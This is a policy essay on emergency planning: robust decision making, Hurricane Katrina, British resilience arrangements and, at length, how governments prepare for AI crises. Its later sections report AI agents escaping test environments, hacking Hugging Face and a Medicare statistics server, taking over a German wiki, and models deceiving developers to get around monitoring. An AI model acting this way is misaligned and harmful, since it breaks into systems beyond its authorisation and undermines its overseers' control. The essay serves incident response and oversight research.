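Capability-based planners usually find more gaps than they can fill. Robust decision making is one way to choose among the options. Lempert, Popper and Bankes developed it at RAND in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003) for cases of "deep uncertainty", in which experts do not know, or cannot agree on, how the world works, how likely different outcomes are, or how to value them.

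In robust decision making, analysts start with possible plans and look for one that would do reasonably well, compared with the alternatives, in a wide range of futures, even if it is not the best plan in any of them. The usual approach is to decide first which future is most likely and then find the best plan for it.

Analysts start with the actions they could take, the factors they cannot control, their measures of success, and a model of how these affect one another. A computer then calculates how each plan performs under hundreds or millions of combinations of the factors they cannot control. The analysts look for combinations in which a promising plan does badly, change the plan, and run the calculations again. They end with a plan that performs acceptably in most cases and a description of the cases in which it would still fail.

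A common measure is "regret", the difference between a plan's result in a given future and the best result any available plan would have achieved in that future. A plan with low regret in every future is never far behind the best choice.

Lempert and colleagues tried the method on economic growth and the environment over the twenty-first century. No fixed policy was robust, so they turned to policies that change as evidence comes in. One set an environmental target with a "safety valve" that relaxed the target if meeting it proved too expensive. The British government's long-term plan for flooding on the Thames uses a similar idea. Engineers monitor the sea level and other indicators, and can raise walls or replace the Thames Barrier sooner if the water rises faster than expected.

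A flexible plan of this kind needs triggers, so it can fail if people measure the wrong thing. The calculations also cover only what analysts put into the model. If analysts built an epidemic model on the assumption that people never infect others before they feel ill, a million runs would not reveal the need to test people without symptoms.

### A worked comparison

Suppose a government can afford only one of two plans. Plan A is designed for the emergency officials expect. It would prevent 80% of the losses in that emergency but only 10% in any other. Plan B, a set of general preparations, would prevent 45% of the losses in any emergency.

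Suppose that all the emergencies would cause equal losses without preparation, and let *p* be the probability that the next emergency is the expected one. On average, plan A would prevent 80*p* + 10(1 − *p*), or 10 + 70*p*, per cent of the losses. This exceeds plan B's 45 per cent only if *p* is greater than 0.5. Officials who care most about the worst case would choose plan B whatever the probability, because plan A might prevent only 10 per cent.

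Comparing the plans by their greatest regret gives a third answer, a tie. Plan B does 35 percentage points worse than plan A in the expected emergency, and plan A does 35 points worse than plan B in any other. If the government could split its budget evenly and get half the benefit of each plan, the mixture would prevent 62.5% of the losses in the expected emergency and 27.5% in any other, so it would never be more than 17.5 points behind the better plan. Some preparations, such as a flood wall, can't be divided this way because half of one protects nobody.

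The answers change if some emergencies are worse than others. The table gives the losses that would remain under each plan, on a scale where an ordinary emergency counts as 100.

| Losses without preparation | Plan A: expected / other | Plan B: expected / other | Plan A is better on average if the expected scenario's probability is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal (100 each) | 20 / 90 | 55 / 55 | 50% |
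| Expected one is four times as bad (400 and 100) | 80 / 90 | 220 / 55 | 20% |
| Others are three times as bad (100 and 300) | 20 / 270 | 55 / 165 | 75% |

In the second row, even a cautious official should choose plan A, because it limits the largest possible loss to 90 units instead of 220. So planning for one scenario can be sensible when that scenario is much worse than the rest, even if it probably won't be the next to occur. Planning for one scenario is hardest to defend when other emergencies would do as much damage or more.

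### Fifteen scenarios and Hurricane Katrina

When the US Department of Homeland Security adopted capability-based planning, 12 of its 15 National Planning Scenarios were terrorist attacks. Officials did not rank the scenarios by risk. This was reasonable in principle, because they meant to use the scenarios only to identify useful capabilities.

But a set of scenarios can favour some abilities even if nobody ranks the scenarios. If planners counted how many scenarios each ability would help with, an ability useful only against terrorism would score 12 out of 15, and one useful only in natural disasters would score at most 3. Mengesha and colleagues point out that if planners give the scenarios no explicit weights, the choice of scenarios becomes the weighting. They also warn that a fixed set goes out of date, and cite the American scenarios as an example.

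The list of capabilities was less lopsided than the scenarios, since most of the 36 applied to any disaster. The bias was clearer in the department's definitions and spending. It defined "protection" as making attacks on important assets less likely and less damaging, although a storm can wreck the same assets. GAO's *DHS' Efforts to Enhance First Responders' All-Hazards Capabilities Continue to Evolve* (2005) reports that the department had awarded state and local governments $11.3 billion in four years, primarily to prepare for terrorism. Yet President George W. Bush had told the department in 2003 to prepare for all hazards, as Nextgov noted.

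Hurricane Katrina struck the Gulf Coast on 29 August 2005, seven weeks after GAO's report. It flooded about 80% of New Orleans and killed more than 1,000 people. Planners had anticipated a very similar disaster. The national hurricane scenario involved about 1,000 deaths and a million evacuees, and in July 2004 FEMA had held an exercise, called Hurricane Pam, in which a storm flooded New Orleans. A shortage of money delayed some of the follow-up work from that exercise.

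Several inquiries examined whether the emphasis on terrorism had weakened the response. The department's inspector general concluded in 2006 that it had, because preparing for terrorism had overshadowed preparing for natural hazards, in practice as well as in appearance. A House committee reported that emergency managers had warned for years about FEMA's decline. Many of them blamed the loss of experienced staff and the department's decision to give FEMA's preparedness work to another office. But the committee noted that local agencies could use terrorism grants to buy equipment useful in other disasters.

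The inquiries found many other causes. In *A Failure of Initiative*, the House committee criticised officials for acting too slowly on accurate forecasts. The mayor of New Orleans ordered a full evacuation less than a day before the storm arrived. A Senate committee blamed neglected warnings, poor decisions, failed communications and weak leadership at every level of government. The White House review found that federal agencies lacked a clear chain of command and that officials did not know their own plans well enough. Engineers working for the US Army found that several floodwalls had collapsed before the water reached the height they were supposed to withstand.

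A better set of national scenarios would not have strengthened those walls or brought the evacuation forward. The 15 scenarios also had little time to have an effect. The department issued its first guidance based on them in the spring of 2005 and did not expect to have the whole system in place until October 2008. The grants and the changes at FEMA began earlier, so they are more likely to have slowed the federal response.

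The Coast Guard, which belonged to the same department, rescued more than 33,000 people after the storm with the boats, helicopters and crews it relied on every day. Its success suggests that a department preoccupied with terrorism could still respond well to a hurricane if it kept its general services strong.

Congress returned most preparedness work to FEMA in 2006. In 2011 President Barack Obama replaced the directive behind the scenarios. FEMA then began asking states and large cities to identify the threats that worried them most and measure their capabilities against those threats.

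### When a general plan is too thin

An all-hazards plan can be too general to help responders much. Every emergency plan should cover advice to the public, for example, but the right advice may be to leave home at once in a wildfire and to stay indoors with the windows shut after a chemical leak. If officials have only an instruction to "issue timely guidance", they must work out the right advice under pressure.

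In the worked example, plan B looked attractive because it prevented 45% of losses in every emergency. If it were so vague that it prevented only 20%, and all the emergencies were equally bad, plan A would be better on average whenever the expected scenario had a probability above about 14%. Advocates of broad planning therefore need to show both that general preparations apply to many emergencies and that they substantially reduce losses.

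Some of the most valuable preparations, such as vaccines, work against only one kind of threat. A radiation detector will not find nerve gas. Iodine tablets protect the thyroid from radioactive iodine, but not from the other radioactive materials that a damaged reactor may release. Training in command and communication cannot replace such equipment and medicines.

Legal powers are harder to classify. Since 2004 British ministers have had a general power to make emergency regulations, but Parliament must approve them within seven days and they expire after 30. Ministers did not use that power even for COVID-19, relying instead on public health law and a new act that officials had partly drafted for influenza. Parliament has good reasons to tightly limit a power that could apply to almost anything, but those limits can make the power less useful than a narrower law written in advance.

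Planners can combine the methods, as FEMA does when it recommends a general plan with annexes for particular hazards. For each proposed purchase or law, they can ask how long it would take to obtain once an emergency began and whether anything else could serve the same purpose. Officials can write a press notice in an hour, so they do not need 50 versions ready, but developing a vaccine or training a laboratory technician takes much longer. By this standard, the portable pumps that American nuclear plants bought after Fukushima were worth buying in advance, and they are useful in more than one kind of accident.

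### Current practice in Britain and the United States

Britain now uses all three methods. The Resilience Action Plan (UK Government, 2025) describes a plan for every risk in the classified national assessment, with one department responsible for each risk. It also includes a commitment to improve "common systems and tools", because officials cannot predict exactly how any risk will unfold. These include a national centre that gathers data during a crisis, emergency alerts to mobile phones, and a training academy. Much of the money is still for particular dangers, including £4.2 billion over three years for flood and coastal erosion defences.

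For the most serious risks, the Cabinet Office has written central plans that set out roughly when it would take over from the responsible department. According to the UK Government, the Cabinet Office has also compared existing plans to find gaps that could appear when one emergency causes another. This should help identify cases where several departments are counting on the same people or supplies.

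The capability-based part is the National Capabilities Assessment, an internal review of how well the government could respond to emergencies. The 2026 edition covered 23 capabilities. For the first time, a dedicated team "red-teamed" the assessment, deliberately looking for weaknesses in it. The Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026), a progress report, mentions "systemic findings" that departments are now addressing, but does not list them. Officials also began assessing local capabilities in September 2024, with a pilot on evacuation and shelter, community resilience and local coordination. They have since added others, such as dealing with floods, cyberattacks and large numbers of deaths.

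In the national assessment, officials judge each capability against the reasonable worst-case scenarios in the government's planning assumptions, so the assessment may not reveal that a capability is missing if those scenarios do not require it. In 2019, for example, a review based on the existing disease scenarios could have approved Britain's small contact-tracing service. The Cabinet Office is reviewing how it assesses risks, partly to consider several scenarios for each risk, and intends to make changes from 2027.

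The government has also sought more criticism from outside. Hallett recommended an independent body, established by law, to examine how well the country is prepared. Ministers refused, arguing that they must remain responsible for their own plans, and chose panels of outside experts instead, with a pilot in December 2025. These panels can question officials and recommend changes, but a permanent body with legal independence could more easily keep pressing complaints that ministers disliked.

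Engineers have contributed much to the case for using several scenarios. The Royal Academy of Engineering's *Building resilience*, published in 2023 after a review for the Cabinet Office, recommends basing decisions mainly on a risk's impact and the country's preparedness. It draws on 17 case studies from industry and government. In one, the operator of Britain's electricity grid used four paths to 2050 when deciding what to build, and looked for investments it would be unlikely to regret on any of them. The report also recommends that officials reassess each risk as often as it changes, rather than on a fixed timetable.

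The Academy's advice to rely less on likelihood makes sense for rare events, but taken too far, it would let anyone with a sufficiently terrible scenario justify unlimited spending. The worked example suggests a middle course, which is to use rough probabilities. Officials choosing between plans A and B need to know only whether the expected scenario's probability is above 50%, not whether it is 60% or 80%. They can often answer that kind of question even when experts disagree about the exact figure.

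In March 2025 President Trump ordered officials to shift US policy on critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems, from an all-hazards approach to a "risk-informed" one. He also asked for a national risk register. This could direct money to the most serious dangers, but it makes it more important that officials choose and rank those dangers well. British officials, by contrast, are trying to rely less on such judgments.

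## Which scenarios AI crisis bodies are built around

Britain opened a government institute for testing advanced AI in November 2023, and other governments soon did the same. Most AI crisis bodies now prepare for a sudden, severe event involving a highly capable model from one of a few large companies. Examples include a terrorist getting help with a biological weapon, criminals automating a cyberattack, or a model escaping its developer's control. Officials look for these dangers mainly by testing models before release and reading what developers tell them.

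### What each body looks for

The main bodies differ more in their powers than in the dangers they put first.

| Body | Main dangers | Where it looks | What it can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, loss of control | Models that companies agree to share, often before release | Test, publish and advise |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, risks from foreign models | Models that companies agree to share, and foreign models after release | Test, advise and write voluntary standards |
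| EU AI Office | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation | Developers' documents and incident reports, and its own tests | Demand information, seek fines and have a model taken off the market |
| China's national emergency plan | AI among many other hazards | Reports from local governments and ministries | Direct the state's emergency services |

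When British ministers renamed the AI Safety Institute in February 2025, they said it would focus on security, not on bias or freedom of speech. The institute works with companies by agreement. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, warns that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to new models, disclosure of incidents, or action when the institute and a company disagree about safety.

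The American centre changed in a similar way in June 2025, when the Commerce Department told it to focus on "demonstrable" risks. It also relies on voluntary agreements.

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, has much stronger powers. The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, and presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. A code of practice published in July 2025 explains how developers can comply. It lists the four dangers in the table, but developers who follow it must also look for others. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign.

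These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2026. Lawmakers have postponed most of the separate rules on high-risk uses of AI, such as recruitment, from August 2026 to December 2027. The rules for AI inside regulated products now take effect in August 2028.

Ten governments, counting the EU as one, formed an international network of AI safety institutes in November 2024. Its members compare testing methods and run joint tests. In December 2025 they replaced "safety" in its name with "measurement, evaluation and science", which describes the work accurately. The network has no role in commanding an emergency response.

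China took an all-hazards approach. Its national emergency plan, revised in February 2025, mentions AI alongside dangers such as epidemics and cyberattacks. The plan grades emergencies by severity and assigns the worst ones to higher levels of government. This provides a chain of command, but the brief mention of AI includes no guidance for officials on how to recognise or stop an AI emergency.

The British and American institutes are best prepared for a danger they find before release, because the company can then delay the model or strengthen its safeguards. If a model is already attacking computers, someone has to find the machines it is running on and switch them off, but neither institute has the power to switch off machines.

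### What a developer must report

According to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), no American federal law clearly requires a company to report that its AI system has broken out of a test environment. Three states have passed their own laws.

| Rule | Start | Deadline for a report |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
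| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | January 2027 | 72 hours |
| EU AI Act, most powerful models | August 2025, enforceable from August 2026 | "Without undue delay" |
| EU code of practice (voluntary) | July 2025 | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

California's trigger is a "critical safety incident", and the other two states use essentially the same definition. It covers four events:

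- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's internal files, and this leads to death or injury
- a "catastrophic risk" comes true and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Only the deception clause can apply before anyone is harmed, so the law would not cover most near misses. Fischer and Presta conclude that no breakout so far has clearly met the definition.

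The EU's definition of a "serious incident" includes death, serious harm to health or property, disruption of critical infrastructure and violations of fundamental rights. An early test of this definition came in July 2026, when OpenAI agents escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI reported this to the AI Office, which found the report insufficient and opened an investigation. It is unclear whether OpenAI had to report the hack, because the Commission's guidance, which counts cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, is not binding. The code of practice allows five days for reporting a serious breach.

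A narrow trigger has some advantages, because agents now do so much work that a duty to report every odd action would overwhelm officials with trivial cases. American missile-warning officers dealt with most doubtful signals in routine calls, without involving senior people. But the state laws mostly have no equivalent of these calls, so nobody has to report an event unless it is critical.

### The agent in the Medicare portal

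In June 2026, OpenAI staff were using an agent to research medical spending. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in the Australian parliament, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from a health research institute. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme.

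The agent had found a way to make the server carry out its instructions without a password. It read parts of internal program files, listed others, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reported that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, later called the direct effects minor and the incident "completely unacceptable".

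The news took 92 days to reach the prime minister's office. For up to 54 of those days, OpenAI did not know what had happened. After the Hugging Face hack, its security team reviewed past training and evaluation runs, and it had recorded the breach by 12 August. The company sent an email 29 days later, on 10 September, to an inbox where members of the public report security flaws. Staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, read it the next day. The prime minister's office, the national cyber security coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived.

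OpenAI's monitoring should have caught the breach first, since the company ran the agent and could have watched its actions. Services Australia could in principle have spotted the strange commands on its server, but it began investigating only after the email. Auditors had already found the agency's arrangements for managing cyber incidents only "partly effective", according to GovTech Review's *Some agencies unprepared for a significant cyber incident* (2024).

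Once OpenAI knew, the obvious channel was the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber security agency, which takes reports of attacks at any hour. OpenAI could have called it in August. The directorate instead heard from Services Australia on 15 September, and the agency did not contact OpenAI for details until a week later, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026). The public inbox OpenAI used was a poor substitute because it was meant for outsiders who had noticed a weakness. OpenAI's email described a "security vulnerability", so staff spent several days checking that the weakness was real. They might have passed the email on sooner if it had begun by saying that an OpenAI agent had broken in.

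The channels designed for AI were even less likely to work. Tests before release are a poor way to catch a model that is already causing trouble inside the company. California's definition probably did not apply because nobody was hurt, and New York's law had not yet taken effect. It was doubtful whether the EU's definition applied even to Hugging Face, and a report to Brussels would not by itself have reached anyone in Canberra. Ordinary laws on cyber incidents mostly require the victim to report, and the victim in this case did not know about the incident.

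The AI bodies had imagined roughly the right kind of event, a cyberattack by a system acting against its developer's wishes, but they had not prepared for a small one that took place during a company's internal work. British disease planners had similarly prepared for a contained outbreak and for a pandemic that infected half the country, but left a gap between the two.

OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and promised to work with the government on how developers should disclose such incidents. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C) led a review of the government's side. PM&C's *Terms of Reference* covered reporting thresholds, how news should reach senior officials, and whether existing penalties deter companies. Ministers accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations in November but did not publish the findings, so outsiders cannot check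 the reasoning. One recommendation, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), is to consider compulsory, time-limited reporting of misaligned behaviour, even when it is not a cyberattack. The government also plans a regulator that could penalise companies that fail to notify it rapidly of cyber incidents.

A reporting deadline would shorten only part of the delay. If OpenAI had had to report within 72 hours of discovering the breach, Australia would have heard by about 15 August, 26 days earlier than it did, but the 54 days before discovery would have been the same. To shorten that period, a regulator would have to check how well companies monitor their own agents.

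### AI as a chronic risk in Britain

British officials divide national risks into acute ones, which are distinct events such as a flood, and chronic ones, which build up over years. Mengesha and colleagues point out that the national risk register treats AI as a chronic influence on other risks and includes no acute AI scenario.

The argument for this approach is sensible. AI can make fraud, disinformation, cyberattacks and biological attacks more likely or more damaging, and Britain already has plans for several of these. A hospital that has lost its computers needs much the same help whether a person or an AI agent attacked it.

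But in Britain, an acute scenario also gives particular people work to do. Without a scenario in which an AI system is itself the emergency, no department has to plan for one, and those conducting the national review of emergency capabilities have no reason to check whether anyone could find and shut down a runaway model. A cyberattack plan might cover the damage to a hospital, but not the model still running on rented computers abroad.

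Mengesha and colleagues partly blame the assessment's rules, which exclude risks with a likelihood below 1 in 100,000 a year and look only a short way ahead. The likelihood rule explains little, because even a risk with a 1 in 1,000 chance a year is 100 times above the threshold. The short horizon could matter more, since officials may reasonably say that a danger has not yet arrived. But even two years covers several generations of AI models, so a short horizon should exclude less for AI than for slower technologies if officials reassess the risk often. The harder problem is that officials must estimate a likelihood at all, when experts disagree so widely about AI.

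The British government has begun to treat AI incidents as possible emergencies. In an October press release, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), the Cabinet Office announced work on how to respond to incidents involving AI agents. Ministers are also considering whether rules for essential services should cover loss of control over AI and whether companies should report near misses. They had not settled the details at the time.

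### Dangers that fall between the bodies

Slow, accumulating harm is hard to fit into California's law because the law's catastrophe threshold applies to a single incident. If an AI system defrauded 20 million people of $100 each, the loss would be $2 billion, but a regulator who counted each theft as a separate incident would find none close to the $1 billion threshold. Britain's chronic category suits this kind of harm better, though it sets no point at which anyone has to act. The EU code comes closest to covering both single incidents and accumulating harm, since it includes manipulation and calls for developers to consider effects on society as a whole.

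Groups of agents are another difficulty, because testers often examine one model at a time. Earlier in 2026, a swarm of agents took over a German wiki site, and OpenAI was responsible for all of them. If agents from several companies caused harm by reacting to one another, each developer might see only ordinary behaviour from its own system and conclude that it had nothing to report.

In the wiki case, OpenAI confirmed the incident only after the news agency Reuters had reported it, Nolan (2026) wrote in Fortune, and unnamed employees said they had known about the swarm for weeks. OpenAI did, however, submit a report to EU regulators, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Files EU Report After AI Agents Hijacked German Website* (2026). Google disclosed that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test only when the *Wall Street Journal* asked about it, nearly two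 months later. Journalists and employees exposed incidents that official channels had not made public. Like nuclear inspectors working from a state's own declaration, AI regulators need some way to learn what a company has left out of its reports. SB 53 protects some employees who report dangers, and a panel of independent experts can send alerts to the AI Office. The British committee lists weak protection for whistleblowers among ten gaps in the country's arrangements.

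Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, weaken almost every part of the system. A developer cannot see how people use the copies, so it may have no incident to report. An order to withdraw the model comes too late for copies that people already have. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee adds that American and Chinese companies make most leading models, outside the reach of British law. Institutes can still test an open-weight model after its release, as CAISI did with models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in 2025. Defenders can learn from these tests what to expect, but testing cannot take the model out of circulation.

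### Why officials put these dangers first

A small institute cannot test for everything, and officials have good reasons to focus on biological weapons. A biological attack could kill a great many people, and governments could not undo it. Testers can also measure whether a model helps with the steps of making a weapon, while a slow decline in public trust is much harder to test for. Developers share the concern, and in May 2025 Anthropic added stronger protections to a new model because it could not rule out that the model would help someone with basic training make such a weapon.

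The cyberattack scenario has the best evidence behind it. The British institute reported in December 2025 that leading models completed apprentice-level hacking tasks about half the time, up from roughly a tenth in early 2024. In 2026, models broke into real organisations during tests and internal runs. Defenders benefit from the same skills. In two pilot projects, the British government used AI to find and help fix more than 1,000 possible weaknesses in official systems.

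The 2026 breakouts also support the decision to study loss of control, since the agents did things their developers had not authorised. They are weaker evidence for the extreme version, in which nobody can regain control. In the Medicare case, OpenAI found no sign that the agent had kept access to the server.

These bodies find cyber and biological dangers partly because those are the dangers they test for, so the number of findings is a poor guide to how AI will cause the most harm. But people noticed the attack on Hugging Face without an institute's test, and cyberattacks would deserve a high priority even if officials ignored every laboratory result.

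No AI crisis body has yet faced a catastrophe. The incidents of 2026 tested whether companies noticed a problem and whom they told, but not whether officials could agree within hours on what was happening or make a foreign cloud company cut off a customer. Most of the damage in those incidents was limited, and waiting a few weeks did little further harm. The Cabinet Office expects a major incident involving AI agents to move faster and spread more widely than the emergencies governments normally handle.

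## Building AI crisis capacity that serves several scenarios

Because AI crisis bodies prepare mainly for a few sudden events, researchers have begun asking which government capabilities would help in many kinds of crisis. Others have worked on when to raise the alarm and what governments could agree on before a crisis. Nobody has tried these proposals in a real AI emergency, so the pandemic and nuclear cases are the best test available.

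### The capability pilot

In summer 2026 Mengesha and colleagues tried out capability-based planning for AI on four classes of threat: loss of control, concentration of power, AI-aided biological attacks, and AI-aided cyberattacks.

The researchers stated the axes along which they varied the scenarios in each class, so that readers could see any bias. Each class had three axes with two settings each, giving eight combinations. The cyberattack scenarios, for example, vary by whether someone intends the harm, whether few or many people have the capability, and whether the AI acts by itself or waits for human approval. When several scenarios fitted one combination, the researchers kept the most severe. Eight scenarios in each of the four classes would make 32, but the paper gives the total as 28 in one place and 29 in another.

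They then listed 65 things a government might need to do, each combining an action with a target, such as cutting off access to a deployed model. They had time to rate only 13 of them, asking five questions about each in each scenario.

| Question | Possible answers |
|---|---|
| Applicable: does the scenario create a need for this? | Yes or no |
| Deployable: could a competent government improvise it in time? | Yes or no |
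| Necessary: would the response fail without it, with no realistic substitute? | Yes or no |
| Effectiveness: how much would it change the outcome? | Three levels |
| Externalities: how much harm would using it cause? | Three levels |

Acting early usually works better, but officials may not yet know they need to act. The raters therefore judged each capability at the earliest point when it was needed in the scenario, a well-meaning government would have known to use it, and it could reach its target.

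The researchers used five decision rules to turn the ratings into priorities. Each rule scores a capability by the share of scenarios in which that capability meets a condition.

| Decision rule | What the capability must do |
|---|---|
| No-regret | Help at least partly, without severe harm |
| Decisive only | Change the course of the crisis, without severe harm |
| Do no harm | Help at least partly, at a cost of only money and effort |
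| Load-bearing | Help at least partly and have no substitute |
| Worst case | Help at least partly and have no substitute, in a scenario that threatens human survival |

Two coordination capabilities, mobilising a country's own institutions and acting jointly with other countries, ranked highest under nearly every rule. If that result holds, a government could start building them before deciding how much risk to accept. The exception was the "decisive only" rule, since coordination helps in many crises but seldom ends one. Under that rule, cutting off deployment scored highest, passing in 32% of scenarios, while mobilising institutions passed in 4%.

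Loss-of-control scenarios were the most demanding. Some needed 12 of the 13 capabilities at once, while the biological scenarios needed few. The gap between what the scenarios required and what a competent government could improvise in time was also largest for loss of control, at 62%, and was 57% for concentration of power. It was smaller for biological attacks (38%) and cyberattacks (36%), where existing agencies could do more.

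Mengesha and colleagues conclude that a response to a loss of control could fail if a single capability is missing. If a government had an independent 90% chance of making each of 12 capabilities work, the chance of all 12 working would be only 28% (0.9^12). But part of a response can succeed while the rest fails, as the Coast Guard showed after Hurricane Katrina.

The researchers say their ranking is tentative. They assigned the ratings themselves instead of asking a panel of experts, and each capability received at most two ratings. Thirteen capabilities in 28 scenarios make 364 pairs, a fifth of the 1,820 in the full set. Governments have never done some of these things, so the ratings are partly informed guesses.

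One rating convention may also favour coordination. Raters assumed that anything a capability relied on was missing, but that anything it handed over to was in place. A coordinating office could therefore get credit for working with containment tools that a government might not have.

The chosen scenarios leave little room for a small event like the Medicare breach, or for harm that builds up slowly, a gap like the one in British disease planning. The lowest level on the severity scale is already a national crisis, and the researchers preferred scenarios with a clear trigger or tangible harm. They could fill the gap by adding axes for size and speed.

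### When to involve other countries

The pilot does not settle when a government should act. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, 2026) proposes a flowchart for one part of that decision, whether an incident needs an international response. The flowchart has eight criteria and three outcomes: escalate the incident, send an alert, or take no international action.

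Officials first ask whether AI helped cause the incident and whether it is in scope. Three kinds of event then lead straight to escalation, even if nobody has confirmed any harm:

- a model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- someone copies a dangerous model's files out of its developer's systems
- an AI system evades its developer's control

In these cases there is little time, the likely harm is severe and irreversible, and the developer may see the danger but not its consequences. For other incidents, officials ask whether the event is part of a pattern, how severe the harm is, whether it is spreading across borders, whether it is reversible, and whether a near miss has exposed a weakness that other systems share.

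The researchers tried the flowchart on ten incidents. Five led to escalation, two to an alert and three to no action. It worked well for distinct events, such as a state-sponsored hacking campaign that used Anthropic's Claude, but was harder to apply to gradual harm. For example, OpenAI had disclosed that about 500,000 ChatGPT users a week showed risk factors such as psychosis or mania. The severity scale had no suitable measure for this, and a chatbot used worldwide will always meet the test for crossing borders, so officials would have to escalate the issue permanently. Gomez and colleagues suggest acting when harm rises above its usual level, as financial regulators do with fraud.

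They also discarded the incident they considered most severe, the Israeli military's reported use of AI to choose targets. They did so because the test excluded military systems, even though their own framework recommends no exclusions.

If OpenAI had decided that the agent in the Medicare portal had evaded its control, the flowchart would have called for escalation at once. Otherwise, it would have led to an alert only if officials thought Australia had narrowly avoided something much worse. The process starts when someone detects an incident, so it would not have helped OpenAI notice the breach sooner.

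### Response plans and agreements drafted in advance

Other proposals deal with what happens after an alarm is raised. The RAND report *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found no consensus on the warning signs of a loss of control and no clear threshold for an emergency response. It recommends that governments agree on a definition of loss of control and criteria for detecting it, and that they consider compulsory reporting. It also recommends that developers rehearse their escalation procedures. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* lists seven possible warning signs, including deception and covertly pursuing goals that conflict with the developer's.

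RAND also tested how officials might react. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of an exercise in which about 50 people in total played the American president's senior security advisers. In the scenario, a cyberattack had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was responsible. A week later in the story, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried it out.

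The players preferred incompatible responses depending on whom they blamed. They wanted to deter China from moving against Taiwan if it had attacked, but they needed China's help to stop an AI agent from spreading if the agent was responsible. They therefore asked for faster ways to identify an attacker, and for measures that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as protecting power, water and military communications. About two-thirds of the players were analysts, and the designers chose to emphasise loss of control. The exercise is good evidence of what informed people would want to know in such a crisis, but weaker evidence of which responses would work.

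*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, Chatham House, 2026) argues that rivalry between the United States and China makes binding agreements nearly impossible for now, but that a crisis could briefly change that. It recommends that governments have draft agreements ready, divided into modules that negotiators can match to the event. It cites the 2016 Kigali Amendment, which phases down a group of refrigerant gases and was fully drafted years before governments were willing to adopt it.

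The Kigali case shows that having a text ready can save time, but those negotiations did not take place in an emergency. The financial crisis of 2007–08 is a closer precedent for an AI crisis. Wilkinson and colleagues attribute the speed of that response partly to central banks, finance ministries and legal powers that already existed. The removal of uranium from Kazakhstan in 1994 supports their explanation, since three American departments combined staff and aircraft they already had.

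A draft can also preserve a mistaken assumption, as the 1972 safeguards agreement did when it limited where inspectors could routinely go. Modules reduce this danger only if some cover events the drafters think unlikely.

Most of these proposals contain some elements for a single threat and others that would be useful against several.

| Proposal | Mainly for one threat | Useful for several |
|---|---|---|
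| Mengesha and colleagues | Tools for containing an AI system | A named lead agency, joint action with allies |
| Gomez and colleagues | The three triggers for immediate escalation | Tests of severity, spread and reversibility |
| Somani and colleagues | A definition and warning signs for loss of control | Reporting duties, protection for whistleblowers, drills |
| Smith and colleagues | Ways to judge a rogue agent's aims | Identifying an attacker, backups for essential services |
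| Wilkinson and colleagues | Agreed limits on particular dangers, such as biological weapons | Back-channels, shared teams of experts, modular agreements |

Other researchers start from general functions or a small set of threats. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) wants the US government to improve at spotting AI risks, adapting policy and responding to incidents. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) examines US government readiness through three scenarios, including loss of control, and borrows methods from counter-terrorism, cybersecurity and pandemic planning. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) argues for general resilience because damaging AI incidents may become a lasting part of life. These approaches can complement one another, since testing a general function requires specific scenarios.

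### Choosing scenarios and testing plans

Governments should write several scenarios for each AI risk, because Britain's two disease scenarios left a wide gap between them. For loss of control, they could include a minor breach that nobody notices for weeks, a system that people can stop only at great cost, and one they cannot stop. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, separates the last two because resilience built beforehand matters most when regaining control is impossible. Planners can draw on existing material, including 12 concrete scenarios in Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025).

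The approach mainly requires expert time, which British officials said they lacked even for a few pandemic scenarios. It could also fail if most of the scenarios resemble one another, as in America's national set, where most involve terrorism. Planners could then count a similar need many times and miss others.

Outsiders should write some of the exercises, because governments have favourite scenarios. Exercise Cygnus, for example, began when it was too late for players to try to stop the disease. Outsiders have favourites too, so governments should vary which outsiders they use. A discussion like RAND's takes two hours, and the players don't need to prepare. A realistic test involving AI developers and cloud companies would cost far more and require them to share sensitive information. Even a good exercise achieves little if nobody has to act on it, as happened after Exercise Alice, so each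 recommendation needs a named official and a deadline.

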